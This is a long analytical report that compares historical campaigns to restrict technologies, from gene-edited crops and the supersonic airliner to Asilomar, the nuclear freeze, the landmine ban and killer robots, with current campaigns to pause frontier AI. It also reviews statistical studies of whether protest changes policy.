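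Under the EU's new regulation on gene-edited plants, a plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticide can't enter category 1 (Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026). These were the traits that companies sold most successfully in the 1990s. National governments can still ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, and organic farmers can't use either category (ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). The European Commission says the law took effect on July 16, 2026, but the old rules apply until July 17, 2028.

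A supporter quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* said that Europe had "chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security". After the vote, Mute Schimpf of Friends of the Earth said that politicians had put the profits of a few biotechnology giants ahead of the rights of the people who feed us, according to Último Segundo. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of modified crops, said the law deregulated the vast majority of "new GMOs". Both sides use much the same arguments as in the 1990s, although supporters now also cite drought and climate change.

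The moratorium ended after less than six years, but the approval system behind it has been in force for more than thirty. The old rules will still apply to crops with genes from unrelated species after the reform.

### The airliner that Congress stopped

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Such a plane creates a shock wave that people below hear as a loud boom. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write in *Advice and Dissent* that government studies and congressional hearings had covered both the boom and the engine noise before Kennedy decided.

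In 1964 the government tested people's tolerance of sonic booms by producing more than 1,200 over Oklahoma City in six months. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms.

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. According to Greenhouse's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms*, the league began with nine members and aimed to stop the entire multibillion-dollar supersonic airliner project. It placed newspaper advertisements and sent information to journalists and politicians, and larger environmental groups later joined the campaign.

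Supporters of an American supersonic airliner warned that if the country gave up, it would lose the market and the jobs, an argument similar to the one now made about China and AI. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) describes how foreign governments were also working on supersonic airliners. Britain and France had combined their efforts to build Concorde.

The supersonic airliner was vulnerable because taxpayers were funding it. Just before the House voted, a congressman put the public investment at more than $1 billion (Congressional Record, 1971). President Nixon had asked for $290 million for two prototypes that year. On March 18, 1971, the House voted 217 to 204 to cut off the money (League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971)), although The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* gives one more vote against the plane. Six days later the Senate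 voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, according to the league's *1971 Scorecard Vote*.

The House margin was so narrow that the campaign may well have made the difference, but members also had other reasons to vote no. Many economists thought the plane would lose money, and in 1969 a panel of Nixon's science advisers had recommended canceling it. Critics of government spending could join environmentalists in voting against it even if they didn't care about noise.

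Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. The ban followed surveys that showed public concern about noise, according to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026).

Other countries did build supersonic airliners, but without much success. The Soviet Union's carried passengers for less than a year. Opponents tried to keep Concorde, which entered service in 1976, out of American airports. The House voted 199 to 188 for one such ban in 1975 (League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1975)) but rejected another by 269 to 126 the next year (League of Conservation Voters' *1976 Scorecard Vote* (1976)). Concorde flew to New York until 2003. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, partly because they used three to four times as much fuel per seat as the largest ordinary jets. The ban on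 supersonic flights over land closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde a few months earlier.

The ban on supersonic flights over land has lasted more than fifty years and may soon end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, and the House passed a bill with the same aim in March 2026, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). That summer the FAA proposed a rule that would let a plane fly at any speed over land if the pressure of its boom on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Pilots can stay within this limit by choosing an altitude and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upward.

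National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental groups are preparing to oppose the proposal. The FAA still has to write rules for takeoff and landing noise, and it aims to finish both sets by mid-2027.

### How far the comparison works for AI

Kolb's finding about first reactors should encourage people who want to prohibit superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet. But advanced AI already has companies, investors and customers, and each new model brings in money that helps pay for the next. A country with several reactors under construction might therefore be a better comparison than Denmark, which refused its first.

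Congress also had an easier job in 1971. It could stop the American SST by refusing to fund it, and the president couldn't veto that refusal. AI companies rely mainly on private money, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them, which the president could veto. Opponents of the SST needed to win only one majority vote, which wouldn't be enough to enact the Sanders-Casar bill.

AI also reaches users much faster than nuclear power. A reactor takes years to build, and everyone knows where it is. Austria's Zwentendorf plant stood finished while Austrians decided whether to switch it on. An AI company can offer a finished model to hundreds of millions of people within days. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and a later referendum cannot recall the copies. Campaigners would need a law requiring approval before training or release to get the delay that opponents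 of nuclear power had automatically. Data centers are the only part of AI that still gives campaigners this delay, which helps explain why they have won more against data centers than against models.

AI looks easier to restrict than modified crops because fewer countries are involved. Farmers in dozens of countries can plant modified seed, whereas companies in the United States and China train most of the leading AI models, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of them. But only a few countries could build supersonic airliners, and the others kept going after America withdrew. Their airliners failed mostly because they were expensive to run. By contrast, a country that kept developing AI after its rivals stopped would probably find plenty of customers.

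A large market may also have less influence over AI than Europe had over wheat, because an AI company can switch off a feature for European users and keep it elsewhere. Monsanto couldn't easily sell modified wheat to Americans and guarantee that none of it reached Europe.

The nuclear histories suggest that it matters what campaigners have ready when an accident happens. After the July attack on Hugging Face, American campaigners had supporters and slogans but nothing like Germany's Greens, who had been in parliament for most of the three decades before Fukushima. Building that kind of organization might be a good use of the years before a worse accident, though this is much less comforting to people who think the first really serious AI accident could kill everyone.

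Lifting a restriction may be harder for AI too. The FAA's old rule limits speed, which is easy to measure but only indirectly related to the noise that bothers people on the ground. Its proposed rule would limit the sonic boom itself. PauseAI's limits on parameters and arithmetic operations resemble the old rule, since they restrict how a company makes a model and not what the model does. To replace them with a limit on danger itself, a regulator would need a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is before anyone uses it, and none exists.

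## Earlier campaigns against weapons and risky research

Biologists in the 1970s also had to limit a technology before anyone could measure its danger. They paused some of their own experiments, agreed on strict rules, and loosened them within a few years as they learned more. Campaigns against weapons have usually found it harder to succeed, because governments don't want to give up weapons their enemies might keep.

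### Why biologists stopped their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a virus that can cause tumors. A colleague worried that the recombinant molecules might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

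By mid-1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Worried scientists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. In July 1974 his group published a letter asking biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that one kind gave bacteria a resistance their species didn't already have, and the other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Many scientists protested, but according to the library they all complied.

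In February 1975, about 150 scientists met with some lawyers and 16 journalists at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to discuss recombinant DNA research. Most of the scientists wanted to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued the rules in June 1976.

The NIH matched the precautions to the suspected danger, from standard laboratory practice for the least worrying experiments to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers for the most worrying. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Biologists could therefore resume their research before establishing how dangerous it was.

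Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them hadn't consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could start an epidemic. But public hearings and a long government review kept the old rules in force until January 1979.

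The NIH then repeatedly loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. In July 1981 it exempted research with the standard laboratory strain, which biologists used in about 80 percent of studies (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Congress passed none of the dozen bills its members had introduced on the subject in 1977 and 1978, including one that would have halted all the research until a risk assessment was complete.

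The pause probably held because it was short and affected few researchers. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on NIH money, and researchers could work on something else for the seven months before Asilomar. Even so, Fredrickson recalled that by 1976 the agreements made there were "losing their hold on the scientists", so a pause of several years might well have collapsed.

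Commercial pressure was also still weak. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, but Genentech, one of the first companies to use it, wasn't founded until 1976. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter on AI was about as long, but it would have applied to companies that were already competing for customers and didn't depend on a government agency for money.

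### Cambridge and the choice of questions

On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH issued its rules, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed City Hall to argue about a laboratory that Harvard wanted for riskier experiments. Mayor Al Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something could crawl out of the lab, "such as a Frankenstein", according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day.

Two weeks later the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels of containment, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended it by another three months (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

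The council also appointed seven residents, none with experience of biological research, to study the question. They included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. They met twice a week for four months, heard scientists on both sides, and agreed that the research should go ahead under rules adapted from the NIH's. In February 1977 the council put this into law, after rejecting Vellucci's amendment to ban the research completely (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

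About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, told Cambridge Day that local oversight helped attract Biogen, which opened there in 1983. Having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more, but the moratorium evidently didn't drive the industry away.

Critics of Asilomar object more to who chose the questions than to the rules. The scientists discussed how to prevent accidental infections, but the organizers had left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that scientists narrowed the debate to the risks they know best and so limited the kinds of regulation society could consider. The organizer of a reunion 25 years later more or less confirmed this, reporting a consensus that the meeting had succeeded only because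 it kept to safety (Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015)).

Ending the pause within months probably required narrowing the questions somewhat, because scientists can test whether a bacterium survives outside a laboratory, but people may never agree on whether to alter human genes. The danger is that scientists then treat the other questions as settled. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that this kind of self-regulation eventually made people distrust science. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for companies, gives a different reason for distrust. He remembers that people took the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign that the work was dangerous.

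The Cambridge panel is also a small precedent for the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants for AI. Its seven laypeople had real influence over the research and chose to allow it, under rules much like those the experts had already written. If an assembly on AI also allowed development to continue under such rules, many of the people who marched for an assembly would be disappointed.

### The nuclear freeze

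The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is the closest precedent for Irreplaceable's slogan. In 1979 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt an "immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons (*The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*). Making the freeze mutual met the objection that America would fall behind if it stopped alone. Irreplaceable has taken up the word "freeze", but Forsberg's demand is more like that of Stop the AI Race, which wants each laboratory to pause if all the others do.

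According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and "Middle America", before bringing the freeze into elections. She won over the public quickly. Between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. In December the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly for two resolutions supporting a freeze, according to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012).

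The nuclear freeze campaign had little success in Congress. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weaker one in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze that October. Neither House resolution would have bound the president. The Democrats included a freeze in their 1984 platform but lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

The superpowers never adopted a freeze. But in 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Historians still dispute how much the protesters influenced it. A textbook entry, *Nuclear Freeze Campaign*, credits the movement with pushing both leaders toward the treaty. George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, said in 1992 that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked.

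Bush was at least partly wrong. The White House paid enough attention to the campaign to set up a special group in the spring of 1982 to counter its influence on public opinion. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* also draws on interviews with Reagan-era officials to argue that the government paid attention to its critics.

His most striking evidence is the origin of the "zero option", Reagan's offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The 1987 treaty had roughly these terms. According to History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the administration got the idea for the offer from protesters' banners.

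This is stronger evidence of the European protesters' influence than of the American freeze campaign's. The banners were about missiles in Europe, and Reagan announced the zero option in November 1981, seven months before the New York march. Wittner thinks the administration adopted it to undermine the protesters.

The Soviet Union rejected the offer for years and accepted something like it only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. He and other former Soviet leaders have denied that American military strength intimidated them. This weakens Bush's explanation but doesn't prove Wittner's, because Gorbachev also had economic reasons to spend less on weapons.

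It is likely that protest made Reagan more willing to negotiate and that a new leader in Moscow made an agreement possible. Wittner overstates the campaign's success when he claims it had achieved its goals by the early 1990s, since the Soviet Union was collapsing by then.

### The mine ban and the countries that left it

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or touches them, often decades after a war ends. In 1996, governments negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement whose members decide by consensus, agreed only to modest limits on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW, and more than 120 signed it in 1997. Countries that join must immediately stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring the mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten (ICBL-CMC,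 *Landmine Monitor 2025*).

Under Canada's approach, supporters didn't have to wait for the great powers. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 countries outside the mine ban treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Other countries still had good reason to join, because clearing mines from a field in Mozambique protects people there regardless of what Russia does.

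A treaty on superintelligence would lack this advantage. If America and China stayed out, members that banned frontier training at home would still face most of the risk.

Five countries have recently left the mine ban, the first to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August (Human Rights Watch (2025)). All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. The Polish legislator Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska argued that almost three million mines had significantly delayed the Russian advance into Ukraine. She added that in a war Poland would have mines on its territory anyway, so some should be its own (UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

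The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged these countries to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war by then, it has to wait until the war ends. This gives a country that fears war a reason to leave before one starts.

Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, though members have no right to do so. It has since produced and used mines, including some delivered by drone (Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026)).

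Simone Wisotzki, a peace researcher, called the withdrawals a dangerous precedent that other members might follow if they felt threatened (Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026)). Few have so far, and the treaty still binds 162 countries, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026 during a conflict of its own. Recorded casualties rose in 2025 for the third year in a row, but about half were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined. Supporters of such treaties should worry that the members who left were the ones who most expected to need the weapon.

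### Thirteen years of talks about killer robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it, and that person may not know exactly what it will hit or when. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), campaigners want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

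Human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing these weapons the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW makes decisions by consensus and had already disappointed opponents of mines. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked any move toward binding rules at the convention's 2021 review conference.

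Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where one country can't block a vote. The assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. In 2025, 156 states supported a further resolution (Stop Killer Robots (2025)), and in October 2026 a committee of the assembly backed negotiations, with 163 states in favor. These resolutions aren't binding. The campaign has had a large majority since the first vote, so winning over a few more small countries would change little.

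The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and seemed more promising. In September, its expert group had adopted by consensus a report (United Nations) that contained elements of possible rules but left open whether they would be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged governments to start negotiating a legal instrument, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed doing so.

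At UN talks on autonomous weapons, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Russia's procedural objections forced the organizers to cancel several meetings (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want such weapons, but it was among those that supported or would have accepted new rules (LB.ua, *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*, 2026).

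After negotiating all night, the 128 members agreed that the experts should spend two more years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Nakamitsu's view has some merit, because the members had talked for more than ten years without even agreeing to draft an instrument. But the campaign set out to stop autonomous weapons before they existed, and armies are now using them in Ukraine.

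Supporters could do what Canada did with the landmine ban and write a treaty without the countries that object. It would be harder to enforce than the mine ban, because a drone that needs its operator's approval to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a software setting.

Despite the CCW's consensus rule, its members agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. PauseAI cites this ban as one of its precedents. Armies gave up very little, because they had hardly begun to use these weapons and could keep lasers that measure distances and guide bombs.

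### Bacteria that nobody has made

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Most molecules of life could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things mainly use one. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and predators, and so spread with little to stop it. The group wrote that research aimed at making one should not be permitted and that funders should refuse to support it, GMWatch reported. According to the research institute JCVI, some of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, which makes their warning more credible.

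So far the request seems to have worked. The group that made it doesn't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they won't pay for it (The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). But the group estimated that the ability to make them was at least a decade away, so nobody has had to give up something they could already build.

Researchers also lose little by stopping. They can still make individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could become useful drugs. The group told the National Academies that whole mirror organisms have limited potential benefits by comparison.

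The Superintelligence Statement proposes a similar trade-off, in which people keep useful AI tools and give up superintelligence. Biologists have a clearer place to draw the line, because a bacterium, unlike a drug molecule, can reproduce. They still disagree about the steps between the two. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some want to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins.

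### When restraint is easier

Restraint seems to be easier when few people can do the thing being restricted, outsiders can check whether they are doing it, armies don't much want it, and people can get most of the benefits some other way. This table gives a rough judgment of each case, with frontier AI for comparison.

| Case | Few actors | Checkable | Military value | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
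| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly, through grants | Low at the time | Other experiments | Pause held |
| Nuclear freeze | Yes, two | Tests yes, production less so | Very high | None | No freeze |
| Anti-personnel mines | No | Mostly | Low for most members until 2022 | Other weapons | Treaty, with five exits |
| Autonomous weapons | No, and the number is growing | Hardly | High | Remotely operated weapons | No treaty |
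| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly, through funders | Probably low | Mirror molecules | Nobody known to be building them |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Partly, through chips and power use | High | Disputed | No general pause |

Only two governments had to agree to a nuclear freeze, and they didn't, so having few actors isn't enough for a campaign to succeed. Military value better distinguishes the successes from the failures, though five well-known cases are weak evidence. Military value can also change after governments sign a ban. Poland and Finland both joined the mine ban in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely.

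A ban can fail unnoticed if no one checks compliance. Johnson records that in June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided not to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because a 1972 treaty already covered it. That treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was secretly running an enormous biological weapons program.

Military value is probably the biggest obstacle to a pause in AI. Armed forces already use it, and a government that expected the next model to determine the outcome of a war would probably treat a pause the way Poland treated the mine ban.

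The campaigners' best reply is that nobody can use a weapon they can't control, so a superintelligence would be more like a mirror bacterium, which could infect the attacker's own population. But governments would have to believe that they couldn't control a superintelligence. Even with mirror life, RAND thinks some people might try to create it because they assume they could control it as a weapon, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND, a research organization, published a strategy on mirror life in July 2026.

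## Statistical studies of whether protest changes policy

Protest has often succeeded in the campaigns people remember, but those campaigns are weak evidence of how often it succeeds overall. Statistical studies that try to correct for this bias suggest that protest sometimes changes policy, mostly when public opinion or powerful politicians already favor the change. None of them shows how often protest has stopped a technology.

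### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose people have run 200 campaigns against new technologies, and 20 of them won a binding restriction. Historians and journalists prefer stories in which something happens, so they write about 16 of the 20 winners but only 9 of the 180 losers. A researcher who reads everything they wrote will find 25 campaigns:

| | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 20 | 180 | 10% |
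| Well-known campaigns | 16 | 9 | 64% |

The researcher could describe all 25 campaigns perfectly and still overestimate the success rate more than sixfold. Missing campaigns can also lead to an underestimate, because a company that drops a plan after a few angry letters may never appear in a newspaper, but most forgotten campaigns probably failed.

A campaign can also get the policy it wants without having caused it. According to a review of the political scientist Marco Giugni's 2004 book *Social Protest and Policy Change*, the things that provoke protest also shift public opinion and push institutions toward change. A reactor accident, for instance, both brings out protesters and alarms regulators. If 10 of the 20 restrictions in the example would have come anyway, campaigners caused a restriction in only 5 percent of their attempts.

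Existing collections of restrained technologies can't show how often protest leads to restraint. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for "technological temptations", cases where people had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back. Its first case studies covered nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group chose cases because restraint had occurred, so they can refute the claim that nobody ever resists a useful technology, but they can't show how common restraint is. Protesters also had little to do with some of the restraint.

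Charlie Harrison wrote more directly about protest in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. He drew lessons for an AI pause from the European campaign against genetically modified crops, which had won a halt. A single successful campaign can suggest what helps, but only a comparison with failed ones can show whether they did the same things.

The data-center votes of November 2026 have a similar problem. Opponents won nearly all of them, but only campaigns with enough support could reach the ballot.

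The best remedy is to choose cases before looking at how they ended. The sociologist William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged powerful interests in the United States between 1800 and 1945. About half won new advantages for the people they represented. Most had some success if we also count groups whose opponents merely came to accept them as legitimate (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010, *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*). But groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power or destroy them rarely succeeded. A permanent ban on frontier training would end much of OpenAI's business, even though PauseAI doesn't want to destroy the company, so Gamson's overall rate is probably too optimistic for the more radical AI campaigns.

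### How often published studies find an effect

Paul Burstein and April Linton (2002) reviewed a decade of articles in leading sociology and political science journals. They found that political organizations, including parties, interest groups and social movements, affected policy no more than about half the time. Burstein has also argued that the apparent effect of protest shrinks or disappears once researchers account for public opinion. If voters turn against a technology, for example, that shift may lead to both marches and laws, and researchers who ignore it will mistakenly attribute the laws to the marches.

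Amenta and colleagues got a more encouraging result from 45 articles, published between 2001 and 2009, that covered 54 movements. All but four of the movements had at least one positive link to a political outcome. The influence was strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20 and weak in 12.

These numbers aren't success rates either, because researchers mostly studied the largest American movements and journals tend to prefer positive findings. Only 3 of 24 studies of the labor, Black civil rights and women's movements found weak influence or none. Of the 30 studies of other movements, 13 found weak, absent or negative influence. Such journals rarely cover movements as small as the one against frontier AI.

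Burstein later selected policy proposals at random, rather than relying on pollsters, interest groups or his own judgment, to avoid studying only prominent issues. A similar sample of proposals to restrict technology would include many that never attracted a demonstration.

Amenta and colleagues also found that in 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the effect depended on something else being in place, such as a sympathetic party in power. Protest had the most influence on whether politicians took up an issue and less on whether they passed a law.

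A demand that attracts supporters can also make a law harder to pass. In 1934 the Townsend Plan, an American organization that demanded pensions of $200 a month for the elderly, quickly gained almost a million members. But it couldn't present coherent testimony to Congress, and opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against its bill, which offered much less. A legislator who wants safety tests for AI might have the same trouble with supporters who call for a freeze.

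### Protest with and without allies

*Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007), the study most closely related to technology, covers the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements. Giugni counted the protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times from 1975 to 1995 and compared each year's count with the change in policy a year later. He measured policy by environmental spending, nuclear power's share of electricity, construction permits for reactors, and defense spending.

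He tested three ways in which protest might work:

- *Directly*: protesters put pressure on the government, and policy changes.
- *Indirectly*: protesters first win over the public or politicians, who then change policy.
- *Jointly*: protest changes policy only when the public or political allies are already on the protesters' side.

Giugni found no direct effect of the kind protesters wanted. Years with more peace protests were followed by larger increases in defense spending, probably because Ronald Reagan's military buildup provoked the protests and then continued. He found no indirect effect on policy either.

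The joint explanation, that protest works in combination with political allies or public opinion, fit the data better. Federal environmental spending grew more after years with both many protests and many supportive statements from politicians. Nuclear power's share of electricity did worse after years with both many protests and strong public opposition to new reactors, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The peace movement had no success even with allies. Giugni concluded that protest has at best a moderate effect, and only with outside support.

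This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Giugni had only 16 to 20 yearly observations for most comparisons and didn't control for other causes. He argued that controls would probably have made the effects even smaller, but controls can also have the opposite effect. For example, Reagan's environmental cuts provoked protests, which could have made an effective movement look ineffective.

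The joint effects have problems too. Supportive statements from politicians were related to environmental spending even without the protests, so the politicians may account for most of the joint effect. In Giugni's own count, nuclear protests peaked after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulators kept some reactors shut after the accident, which reduced nuclear output regardless of the protests. Because a reactor takes many years to build, a comparison one year later would also miss most of the effect of delaying construction.

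Another study of the same movement reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Jon Agnone analyzed 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994 and found that street protest did more than working inside the system, according to the University of Washington's *research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). The results may differ partly because Agnone looked at laws and Giugni at money. Agnone's period also includes the years around 1970, when Congress passed several of the main American environmental laws, while Giugni's data start afterward. Protest may have mattered more while the basic rules were still unwritten, which would be good news for AI campaigners. But the environment was also newly popular with voters in those years, so Burstein's objection applies.

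### Rain on Tax Day

To separate the effect of a protest from the mood behind it, a researcher needs something that changes the protest's size but has nothing to do with politics. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing American taxes, when it rained on some rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the rallies that day.

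The method has five steps:

1. Madestam and colleagues sorted 2,758 counties into 588 where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day and 2,170 where it didn't.
2. They compared counties with a similar usual chance of rain in April, adjusting for region, population, income, past votes and other differences. Before the rallies, the rainy and dry counties had voted much alike.
3. They measured how much rain reduced attendance. On average 0.16 percent of a county's population protested, and rain lowered this by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
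4. They compared the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives. In dry counties, Republican votes as a share of the population were 1.04 percentage points higher.
5. They divided the difference in votes by the difference in attendance. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester.

The effects went beyond elections. In October 2010, when average strong support for the Tea Party was 12 percent, people in districts that had been dry were about 6 percentage points more likely to support it strongly. Their representatives cast roughly one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group scored that year. Democratic representatives from dry districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

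Protesters don't usually persuade a dozen people each by holding up signs, so something else must have multiplied the effect. Madestam and colleagues think that people met at the first rallies, formed groups and then spent more than a year recruiting their neighbors. Counties where it stayed dry on the day of those rallies later had more local organizers, and much larger rallies the following April. The effect didn't fade as politicians got better information from polls, which suggests they weren't only learning from the crowds how popular the Tea Party was.

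The figure of 12 votes is less certain than the finding that the rallies mattered. It depends on the assumption that rain affected the election only by keeping people away from the rallies. But rain also makes a rally miserable for those who attend, and it may discourage reporters. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge both problems. If wet protesters went home early without meeting anyone, the calculation wrongly attributes all the lost votes to lower attendance.

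Rain also falls over whole regions at once, so the rainfall pattern on the day of the rallies might match a political pattern by chance. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rain from hundreds of other April days between 1980 and 2008, when it could not have affected the rallies. For the Republican share of the vote, about 9 percent of these days gave an effect at least as large, in either direction, as the day of the rallies did, which is too many for this result to be convincing alone. When they averaged all the outcomes together, about 3 percent of the days did, which is more convincing.

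Madestam and colleagues also estimated that the rallies won Republicans between 3.2 and 5.8 million votes nationally, but warned that this was a rough calculation. It is probably the least reliable number in the study. Comparing rainy and dry counties can't show what would have happened without any rallies, because national television showed the same pictures in both.

### Peaceful and violent protest

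Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In presidential elections, counties near peaceful protests gave 1.6 to 2.5 percent more of the vote to Democrats, who were by then the party more associated with civil rights. Peaceful protests also led newspapers and members of Congress to talk more about civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, public discussion moved toward crime and riots.

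Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., to estimate how violent protests affected voting. He estimated that they moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent that year, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon. The range is wide, and the election was close enough that many things could have decided it.

Wasow's evidence on peaceful protest is weaker than his evidence on violent protest, because organizers chose where to march but nobody controlled the rainfall. Still, his results agree with the experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for a movement, and they come from real elections. They don't establish what effect a blockade of an AI company would have, because a nonviolent sit-in can also be very disruptive, as some of the most effective civil rights protests were.

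### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that protesters need outside support to change policy. AI campaigners have much more support for safety rules than for a ban, so if Giugni is right about joint effects, protest is more likely to help bring about compulsory testing than a halt.

Frontier AI is also a harder subject for campaigns because it involves both the military and a great deal of money. Amenta and colleagues list policies that involve either one among the kinds that movements have trouble influencing. A county's decision on a data center involves less of both, at least for the officials who make it, which fits the better record of data center campaigns.

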